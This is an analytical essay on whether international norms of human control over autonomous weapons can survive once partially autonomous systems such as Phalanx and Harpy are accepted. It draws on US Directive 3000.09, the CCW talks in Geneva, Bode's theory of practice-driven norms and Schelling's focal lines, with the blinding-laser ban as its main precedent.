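# Can arms-control norms on autonomous weapons hold once partial autonomy is accepted?

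## What partial autonomy is and what states have agreed about it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human carrying out those tasks. The definition covers any weapon that can do this, however simple its software. Many military drones fall outside it because a remote pilot makes every decision about targets and force, while some weapons that meet it contain no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews pointed out after the latest round of UN talks. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

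A partially autonomous weapon falls between one under manual control and one that finds and attacks targets on its own. It performs some targeting functions, or all of them within set limits, while a human keeps a defined role. Armed forces accepted such weapons decades ago. With these weapons already in their arsenals, states are now trying to agree on a norm that would keep humans in control of the use of force.

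### Approval, supervision and full autonomy

Under human approval, a person must authorise each attack. The Javelin anti-tank missile works this way. A soldier picks out a vehicle through the sight, locks the missile's seeker on to it and fires. The missile then steers itself towards that vehicle while the soldier takes cover.

A human-supervised weapon attacks unless a person stops it. Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it searches for objects, tracks them, determines whether they are threats and opens fire, while a sailor watches and can halt it. When a missile approaches just above the sea, the crew has only seconds to respond, which is too little time to approve each burst.

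A fully autonomous weapon does not need anyone to approve or watch its attacks. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, or expendable armed drone that waits over an area and dives on a target. It detects radar emissions and attacks their source. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, according to *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a briefing by the US Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service. The briefing also lists reported exports to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

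Some weapons do not fit these labels neatly. A Phalanx in automatic mode meets the definition of an autonomous weapon even with a sailor standing beside it. The Harpy's crew still choose the area and the time of launch, and the drone can home only on radars, so a government that owned Harpies could plausibly describe them as partially autonomous within set limits.

States accepted such weapons well before they began to negotiate over them. Navies laid mines in great numbers in both world wars, and a moored contact mine explodes against any hull that touches it, long after the crew that laid it has left. The American Patriot air-defence system, in service since the 1980s, can run in a supervised automatic mode; its batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. The Harpy dates from the 1990s. International talks on autonomous weapons began only in 2014. According to the Congressional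 Research Service, the talks exclude existing weapons, and delegates therefore treat any ban as pre-emptive.

That exclusion spares navies from having to defend their ship guns in Geneva, but it creates a problem for the drafters of any new rule. If the rule judges weapons by their function, they will have to explain why a function Phalanx has performed for more than forty years is acceptable when a new weapon performs it against a different kind of target.

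### Norms, treaties and customary law

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Evidence of a norm includes both what governments do and how they excuse themselves, because a state that denies or hides a breach concedes that the standard exists. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. Customary law binds states in general without their signature, but it forms only when a practice is widespread and consistent and states believe the law requires it. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

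A norm can exist without a treaty behind it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars regard that restraint as a norm, although no treaty bars the states that own nuclear weapons from using them. A treaty can also stay in force after its parties have stopped taking it seriously.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. It would also be hard to argue that a customary rule specific to them has formed, since major military powers openly resist such a treaty. International humanitarian law (IHL), the general law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with any weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. But it has no rule on how much of the targeting a machine may do.

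States have also made a few softer commitments. In 2019 the parties to the UN talks agreed on guiding principles, including that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions about the use of force. In November 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The 2019 principle on human responsibility demands less than human control would. A commander can be answerable for a strike that no human selected, and a state could fully comply with the principle while fielding weapons that nobody supervises.

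### The American rule: Directive 3000.09

The United States set its own policy before the talks began, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", with causes ranging from coding errors to enemy cyber attacks. The directive's original purpose was therefore engineering safety and command discipline, which explains much of what it includes and omits.

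The directive's categories, like those above, follow the operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists them. Semi-autonomous weapons, or "human in the loop", engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With supervised autonomous weapons, or "human on the loop", operators can monitor and halt an engagement. Autonomous weapons, or "human out of the loop", select and engage targets with no further intervention after activation. Because the semi-autonomous category allows groups of targets, an operator who selects a column of vehicles has arguably made the human choice it requires, even if the weapon selects which vehicle to hit. The directive excludes several things, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines.

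Designers of every weapon that the directive covers must allow the people in charge of it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, all of which people can decide before they switch it on. The directive does not require a person to control the weapon or approve each strike, though readers often assume it does, and US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and said that no single level of judgment suits every context. On this reading, a commander who understands a weapon's limits and releases it over a given area for a given hour may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody looks at any of the targets.

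The firm requirements are procedural. Developers must test a weapon against realistic and adaptive opponents. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for more input. If its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

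A revision in January 2023 kept this structure. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but according to the trade publication Breaking Defense it imposed no major new limits on development. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), stressed that people who authorise or operate such weapons must still do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

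Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the department applies these requirements, because it has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive is therefore good evidence of what the United States is prepared to promise, but much weaker evidence of what it does.

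It is also up for revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but not to notify the public.

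The memorandum gives some idea of the intended direction. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in it. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition describes supervision better than approval. However, the memorandum covers AI across national security, so its general definition should not be treated as a rule for weapons.

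Critics objected within days. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, warning that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting American bases or overflight (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) argued more mildly, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

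In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, a document separate from the directive, without announcing the change. The new text anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is accurate, American practice is stricter than the directive requires. The directive would then offer little protection if practice relaxed, because the armed forces could move from human approval to human supervision, or beyond it, without breaking or amending the directive.

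### The talks in Geneva and the votes in New York

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Informal expert meetings started in 2014. In 2017 the parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since.

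The group had no agreed definition of its subject until November 2024, when it provisionally settled on a weapon system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. The wording is close to the Pentagon's. By the autumn of 2026 the experts had also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. They did so only after the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed, including human verification of targets, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post.

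Governments want different things from such an instrument. About 30 have called for a pre-emptive ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of IHL, favours a two-tier approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the use of the rest. The second tier openly accepts some autonomy. The United States has consistently opposed a ban, arguing that these weapons may spare civilians through greater accuracy and that existing IHL suffices. Russia makes a similar argument about accuracy and adds that a pre-emptive ban on a whole class of weapons has no proper legal precedent. China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that are lethal, autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn by themselves. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service observe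 that such weapons would already be illegal, so the Chinese proposal would forbid very little that a serious military wants.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its resolutions put governments on record without binding them. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. In October 2026, 163 supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Five voted against, and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) listed them as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Four of those five are also parties to the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision.

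The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations at least begin. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the week. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributed the diluted result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and advocacy groups laid most of the blame on Russia. Much of the bargaining took place in sessions closed to observers, so outsiders only partly know who refused what.

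The parties compromised on the verb, agreeing that the GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument. The experts are to develop a text on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and in 2028 recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews and other reporters that the route to a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision a two-year postponement.

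Nakamitsu's reading is correct but incomplete. A mandate to develop an instrument is more than the group had before, and states that argue over a draft have to say what they would accept. But they have only postponed the dispute about legal force to 2028, when the same consensus rule will apply to the same governments, and by then more of these weapons will probably be in service. Supporters of a treaty could instead take the matter to the General Assembly, where they have the votes. They would get a text sooner, but the states whose weapons matter most might well not take part.

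Some scholars expect a norm of human control to fail in these conditions, because each weapon that armed forces accept lowers the amount of human control that states regard as normal. Others think a limited rule can last alongside permitted autonomy if governments can recognise what the rule forbids and detect violations. A more sceptical camp expects armies to field whatever gives them a military advantage, however the rule is worded. Several governments say existing law is already sufficient.

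## The view that accepted practice lowers the standard of human control

Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, argues with her colleagues Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts that both armed forces and diplomats create norms. They say engineers and weapon crews have been deciding how much human control is enough since the 1960s, long before diplomats raised the question in Geneva. A norm of human control therefore already exists, but it is weaker than treaty supporters want, and each newly accepted weapon may weaken it further.

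### How a habit becomes a standard

Scholars of international norms have mostly studied public argument, in which campaigners persuade some governments and then press the others. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, object that this approach leaves out what soldiers and engineers were already doing before the argument began. They distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as respect for human rights, from procedural norms about what works inside an organisation, such as efficiency, obedience to orders or keeping one's own troops alive.

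Bode and Huelss think that procedures, which are usually assumed to put principles into effect, can also determine what a principle means when it is vague. The principle of human control is very vague. Governments that endorse it rarely say how much time an operator needs or what the operator must know about the target, so the way crews ordinarily work becomes the standard by default.

In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) distinguishes two dimensions of every norm, normality (what people usually do) and normativity (what they hold to be right), and explains how the first can turn into the second. People who have worked with an arrangement for years stop seeing it as a choice. When asked whether it is acceptable, they judge it by whether it works, and since it works and everyone uses it, they call it appropriate.

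Bode and Huelss illustrate this with American drone strikes. Military arguments about precision and the safety of American troops became public arguments for the strikes' legitimacy. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the country. But the poll does not show that repeated strikes produced this approval, since voters might have approved before the first strike.

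### From one weapon to the next

The process starts with a design choice. From the 1960s, navies feared that crews could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so engineers transferred more and more of the targeting work to machines. For example, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports that software on the French Crotale air-defence system automates detection and tracking, and that the operator has only a limited time to override its choice of sensor. The designers were trying to stop missiles, which did not require them to have a general view on human control.

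The design then becomes routine as crews train on it, come to rely on it, and supervise the weapon instead of aiming it themselves. Operators of some systems have as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a proposed target, Bode said in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, an interview for the European Research Council (Ruigrok, 2026).

Next, doctrine writers and legal reviewers treat the routine as adequate. Manuals describe what crews already do. Since IHL has no specific rule on autonomy, lawyers who review a new weapon can plausibly reason that a human role already accepted in one weapon is good enough for another. The evidence for this step is the weakest, because governments rarely publish their legal reviews. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates AI initiating actions while humans monitor. We would expect this kind of document if Bode's argument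 is right, but it does not show that earlier routines caused the change.

Diplomats could interrupt the process by asking whether the operators of existing weapons really control them. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) found that delegations to the Group of Governmental Experts ignored existing practice, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it positively, but did not scrutinise it. According to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, those who distanced themselves said that existing weapons are a separate matter because they have human operators, while others held the same weapons up as "best practices". The decision to leave existing weapons out of the talks made it easier to avoid scrutinising them.

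The reduced human role then becomes the baseline for the next weapon. A further small reduction looks modest compared with what armed forces already accept, and once one state has the new weapon, its rivals feel pressure to follow. Bode sees the same pattern in air-defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems (software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides). She stresses that nobody planned the result. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss call this process "silent norm-making".

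### What the AutoNorms researchers did and found

Much of the evidence comes from AutoNorms, a project that Bode has led since August 2020 with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. It planned to follow emerging norms in the armed forces, international diplomacy, technology with both civilian and military uses, and popular culture in China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. By January 2025 the team had published most fully on the general theory and had started to track norms in China, Russia and the United States.

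Because of secrecy, the researchers could not watch military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China. Instead, they observed UN meetings and talked informally with diplomats and experts, some of whom spoke more freely in closed sessions. They also read manufacturers' press releases, brochures and interviews, and compared military systems with civilian products that use similar technology and are better documented.

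The team's main finding is that the norm emerging from practice has what CORDIS calls a "minimum quality". It gives people a reduced role in specific decisions to use force, and armed forces regard that role as appropriate and normal. The team also traced national positions in Geneva to influences that have little to do with operating weapons, connecting Russia's position with its pursuit of status and the American position with stories about AI from popular culture. These findings complicate the account because they suggest that status or popular culture may influence a government's stance in the talks as much as what its gun crews do.

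The evidence is also uneven. Bode told Ruigrok that major failures often made people readier to talk and produced more reports on how systems worked. Her study of air defence with Watts accordingly rests on five disasters, three in which crews shot down airliners and two in which they hit their own side. Such cases show much more about how supervision fails than about how often it succeeds, so a researcher who relies on them will probably find human control weaker than it usually is. The finding that operators can have too little time or information is therefore well supported, but the claim that armed forces in general now regard this as proper depends more on inference.

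A follow-up project, AutoPractices (June 2024 to December 2025), studied which practices would strengthen the human role. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports its interim results. The team recruited 47 participants with legal, military, technical, political and campaigning backgrounds, collected their views through an open-ended survey and interviews, and discussed a draft with them at two workshops.

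By then the researchers preferred the term "human agency", which they defined as a person's ability to do three things: understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, deliberate and decide in time, and act to change how the system is used. An operator with ten seconds to decide and no independent view of the target would probably lack the second ability, even with a working stop button.

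The team drew eight themes from the answers, including testing, training, accountability and the possibility of human intervention at every stage of a system's life. It recommends that developers build in cues that show users when a system is not working as planned, and that armed forces adapt or retire systems whose performance does not match the legal and political limits set at the start. It also recommends that no AI system reduce the human decision to a veto or nominal approval. The project's final product is a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users, which appeared in January 2026 according to CORDIS.

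AutoPractices does not test the theory, because the participants said what armed forces should do and nobody measured whether armed forces do it. But it shows that Bode and her colleagues do not regard decline as inevitable. Different routines should be able to raise the standard of human control if existing ones can lower it.

### The case for an early treaty

Drone Wars UK, an advocacy group, co-published Bode and Watts's air-defence study in 2021. Campaigners can use this research mainly to argue about timing. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that existing practice may make binding rules harder to agree, because governments will defend what they already own and regard as normal. On this reasoning, the two-year postponement that Beatrice Fihn criticised after the 2026 review conference sets negotiators back by more than two years, because armed forces will spend 2027 and 2028 adding to the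 practice that negotiators must then accommodate or overturn.

History offers some support for this view. States banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational, but regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war. Stop Killer Robots has long wanted a preventive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that concern about the loss of human control and judgement motivated the ICRC's 2021 call for binding rules.

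However, autonomous weapons do not fit the laser precedent well, since armed forces have owned some of them for decades. The theory also gives treaty supporters a reason for caution, because negotiators will write the lowered standard into law if they exempt existing weapons or define human control loosely enough for every existing weapon to pass. Crews could weaken even a good treaty through their daily use of the weapons. Bode told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding law but that ministries, military trainers and industry would have to put it into practice. Her work therefore supports early action more clearly than it supports a treaty alone.

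### Objections and replies

Lawyers will point out that repeated use of a weapon does not necessarily show that a state believes the use is lawful. A crew that switches Phalanx to automatic because a missile is seconds away has taken no position on what the law allows elsewhere. Bode and Huelss conceded the legal point in 2018, when they wrote that the practices emerging around drones were far from meeting the requirements of customary law and that very few states had the most advanced weapons.

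Bode replies by separating "state practice", the legal term, from "state practices" in the sociologist's sense of patterned ways of doing things. These practices can change what officials consider proper without ever becoming law. This distinction answers the lawyers, but it makes a norm hard to tell apart from a habit. Bode accepts that not every practice creates a norm, and she says that whether a contested practice gains full acceptance is an open, empirical question. She and Huelss also reject the common view that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it guides. This risks circularity, because a researcher who infers a norm from what armies do cannot then use the norm to explain why they do it.

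This matters most for the last step, where accepting one weapon leads to accepting the next. Navies automated their guns and armies later bought loitering munitions, but both may have wanted to act faster than a human can. If so, armies would have bought the munitions whether or not anyone had accepted the naval guns. To show that acceptance carried over, Bode would need evidence that designers, lawyers or officials cited an older weapon to justify a newer one. The closest evidence comes from the diplomats who praised existing systems as best practice, because they stated their approval explicitly.

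Silence is weaker evidence, because a delegation may ignore existing weapons for reasons other than acceptance. Their details may be secret, the agenda may exclude them, or the delegation may fear giving its opponents an argument. Distancing can count in favour of a strong norm, since a delegate who says that a ship's gun is different because a sailor supervises it has affirmed that someone must supervise. Bode would answer that the delegate has affirmed only that a person must be present, and that this person may do little more than approve the machine's output. She is right that presence is not enough, but her point shows only that diplomats neglected the quality of control, not that they agreed to a low standard.

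Practice can also tighten human control, particularly after accidents or when militaries fear them. Directive 3000.09 added tests and senior approval to prevent unintended engagements. Bode and Huelss themselves note that the American armed forces cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes despite heavy investment, and that officers trained to value control resist handing it to software. They reply that the overall trend is still towards autonomy, because its perceived advantages put pressure on every rival. This may well be correct, but it is a forecast about military competition. By itself, the theory that routines shape standards would fit a rising standard equally well.

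Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, raises a different objection, that control does not require a person at the moment of attack. He argues that commanders can keep clear lines of control and responsibility over an unsupervised weapon if they set its targets and operating limits beforehand. If he is right, a smaller role for the operator does not necessarily reduce human control overall, and part of the decline Bode describes is only a shift to an earlier decision. Bode answers that circumstances can change after a loitering munition is activated and before it strikes. How much this matters depends on the time and place, because circumstances are less likely to change during an hour over open sea than during an hour over a town. Her later work partly supports Wood's position, since she looks for human agency across a weapon's whole life, including design and testing.

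### What would count against the view

Unless some observation could count against it, Bode's account could be made to fit almost anything, since praise for existing weapons could be read as approval and silence as acceptance. The most informative evidence would be a defence ministry rejecting a new weapon because its operators would have too little time to judge a target, even though operators of a weapon already in service have no more time. Several such refusals, especially in wartime, would indicate that accepted weapons do not set the baseline for human control. So would armed forces consistently giving operators more time and information with each generation of a weapon.

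The drafting in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 will be another test of Bode's view. If governments agree on a minimum of human control that some of their own weapons fail to meet, accepted practice will have influenced them less than she expects. A weak text would be little evidence for her view, because states that want military freedom would write one anyway. A delegation citing a ship's Phalanx gun to defend a weapon that targets people on land would be much better evidence.

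## The view that a limited rule can last even when some autonomy is allowed

Some limits on weapons have lasted even though states accepted something close to what they forbid, which makes Bode's account less worrying. Armies have used lasers for decades to measure distances and aim weapons without adopting lasers built to blind people, and states have fought many wars since 1945 with increasingly powerful conventional weapons but no nuclear ones. Supporters of a limited rule on autonomous weapons think it could last in the same way, provided it forbids something governments can recognise.

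### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

In *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) explained how enemies who barely communicate can still keep limits in war. Each side shows by its actions which limit it is willing to observe, and the other has to infer that limit from the pattern. Because complicated limits are easily misread, rivals tend to settle on a boundary that both would pick without discussion, such as a river, a coastline or the complete absence of a weapon. Such a focal line differs in kind from the alternatives, so nobody has to negotiate exactly where it runs.

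Schelling's main example was nuclear weapons, in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. If a government may use ten, he asked, why not eleven, or a hundred? If it may use them only against troops in the field, how close to a village can those troops be? A rule of "no nuclear weapons" avoids these questions, and Schelling thought "no gas" had been equally simple in the Second World War.

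In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that the in-between positions are unstable because each side would usually rather concede a little than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other. Neither can convincingly stand firm at one point on a scale when the next point is almost the same. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, his opponent will expect him to keep going.

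A rule on autonomous weapons looks hard to sustain once some autonomy is accepted. The simplest rule, that no weapon may select its own targets, is no longer available, because navies have Phalanx and several armies have the Harpy. A rule that permits some autonomy has to specify how many seconds an operator needs or how long a drone may search, and any limit it sets could be slightly looser. In her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, Anne-Marie Slaughter recalls Schelling's story of a child whose parent forbids him to go into the water. He puts only his feet in, says he is not "in" the water, and is soon swimming almost out of sight. Bode describes much the same progression in weapons.

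However, Schelling thought a limit could still allow some things. American aid to the French in Indochina, he wrote, was persuasively limited to "material, not people". The United States could send a great deal of equipment without blurring that limit, because sending soldiers would have been a different kind of act. But once it had sent some ground troops, it could not easily have convinced anyone that it would send no more. "None" therefore needs to apply to only one recognisable category. A rule could let machines attack missiles, radars and ships on their own but forbid any autonomous attack on people. Countries could then keep Phalanx, Patriot and the Harpy.

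This line is somewhat arbitrary, since ships and tanks have people inside them. That would not have troubled Schelling, who thought the line between nuclear and conventional explosives also rested on convention. A bigger problem is that a dead soldier's body does not show whether a person or a program selected him as a target, and Schelling expected limits to last best when everyone can see a violation.

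Diplomats can also write down details that enemies in wartime cannot convey by their actions. Schelling thought focal lines still had some force when the parties could talk, but less. He noted that countries fighting in the Second World War largely followed detailed Geneva rules on prisoners and hospitals. He attributed this to reciprocity and to the availability of a finished text when nobody could negotiate another. A fairly detailed rule on autonomy might therefore also hold in wartime if states agreed on it beforehand.

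### What the ICRC would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC's two-tier approach would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that target objects. It would also ban unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC described in 2021 as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest by limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring supervision by a person who can intervene in time.

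The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compared these aims with the draft text the experts were considering. The draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. But it did not prohibit weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed an earlier restriction on the kinds of object that autonomous weapons may attack. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations and asked for both provisions to be included.

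The prohibition would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that has a target profile representing people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so many governments have already accepted similar language for one type of weapon.

The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who is a lawful target while fighting becomes protected once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals, and to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort under human rights law.

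Under the restriction, the remaining weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. IHL also permits attacks on ordinary objects that have become military through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An autonomous weapon activated during that time could hit the bus after it has returned to civilian use. A warship is much less likely to change status, so the restriction would partly answer Bode's reply to Wood about what can change between launch and strike.

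By Schelling's reasoning, some parts of this package should last longer than others. The ban on targeting people rests on a difference in kind, and the list of military objects nearly does. Predictability, duration and area are matters of degree, so armed forces could gradually relax the rules on them, with no obvious place to stop.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign on autonomous weapons with those on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions to see what sort of rule campaigners could win. Earlier campaigners could point to a particular weapon and the injuries it caused. Because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, Rosert and Sauer advised against copying the earlier campaigns and favoured a positive duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a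 category of weapon.

In a 2019 article they also urged campaigners to put human dignity first. The complaint that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians will weaken if the machines improve, but the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill will not. This emphasis on dignity fits imperfectly with their other recommendation, a general duty of human control. Dignity is a good reason to forbid autonomous attacks on people, but it hardly matters when a ship's gun destroys a missile. A general duty of human control would cover more weapons, but governments would again have to settle how much control is enough.

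### The precedent of blinding lasers

The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, is the best example of a narrow rule surviving alongside permitted uses. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. As VICE's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* notes, the ban concerns "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. The protocol defines blindness partly by a measurement, visual acuity below 20/200 in both eyes.

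Armies may still use lasers to find a target's range, guide weapons or temporarily dazzle people. If a range-finder happens to blind a soldier, the protocol on blinding lasers treats this as an incidental effect outside the ban, although its parties must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone. The ban covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently, so millions of lawful lasers do not undermine it.

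Sweden had proposed a broader ban in 1988, on any use of lasers as anti-personnel weapons. According to a legal memorandum in the ICRC's casebook, the proposal made no progress with disarmament delegates in Geneva that April or at a UN special session in New York that June. The memorandum also recorded that range-finding was accepted as lawful, along with any blinding incidental to it. Seven years later states agreed to the narrower ban, probably in part because they could keep the lasers they relied on.

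Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons before they existed. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She accepted that the protocol had been remarkably successful, since no state had used such a laser in armed conflict, but argued that the reasons for its success do not apply to autonomous weapons.

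Crootof combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for example, if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if armed forces have not yet integrated it, if the ban has a clear and narrow scope, and if others can identify violations. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, and dazzlers could often do the same job. For autonomous weapons, she found that only the engagement of civil society favoured a ban. Some autonomous weapons were already in service, and such weapons were uniquely useful where people react too slowly. The scope of a ban was also unclear. Earlier that year, in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof had complained that nobody had coherently defined autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of war.

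Crootof's objection is strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but weaker against the ICRC's proposal, because a ban on autonomous attacks on people is narrower and armed forces have many other ways to attack people, including drones with human pilots. Crootof also thought states might regulate weapons they refuse to ban, as they had with nuclear weapons. Ideally, she wanted a framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

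Several of her conditions still count against the narrower ban. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a machine had selected a human target. When jamming cuts the pilot's link, a piloted drone is a poor substitute for one that can finish the attack alone. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine, so negotiators may have little time before armies come to depend on them. Like Sweden's failed proposal, the ICRC's ban on targeting people covers a whole class of anti-personnel use.

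Others object to the laser rule itself. In Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, one contributor found it anomalous that the law forbids a laser that blinds an enemy but permits one that incinerates him. He argued elsewhere on the site that bans on particular technologies may become obsolete as science advances, for instance if doctors learn to treat blindness. Crootof also called the distinction "morally bizarre". If Schelling is right, an odd line can still last, and this one has lasted for three decades. But few armies seem to have badly wanted blinding lasers, so the protocol has not faced the military pressure that a rule on autonomous weapons would.

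### How support for a rule spreads

Governments also have to adopt a line, however good it is. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the growth of a norm into three stages. In the first, committed advocates persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm passes a tipping point and enters the second stage, a "cascade", in which others join because they feel pressure to conform or want legitimacy and esteem. In the third, people take the norm for granted, as they now do with the immunity of medical staff in war.

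The example of medical staff also bears on Bode's argument, because a stricter standard replaced an established military practice. Commanders once treated captured medical personnel and supplies as spoils of war. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, and he and his colleagues later persuaded commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. But the new rule hindered commanders relatively little, and it is much harder to show that human control is compatible with winning when the enemy's drones react faster.

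Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states adopt it. Twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and by their count 124 joined the treaty that December.

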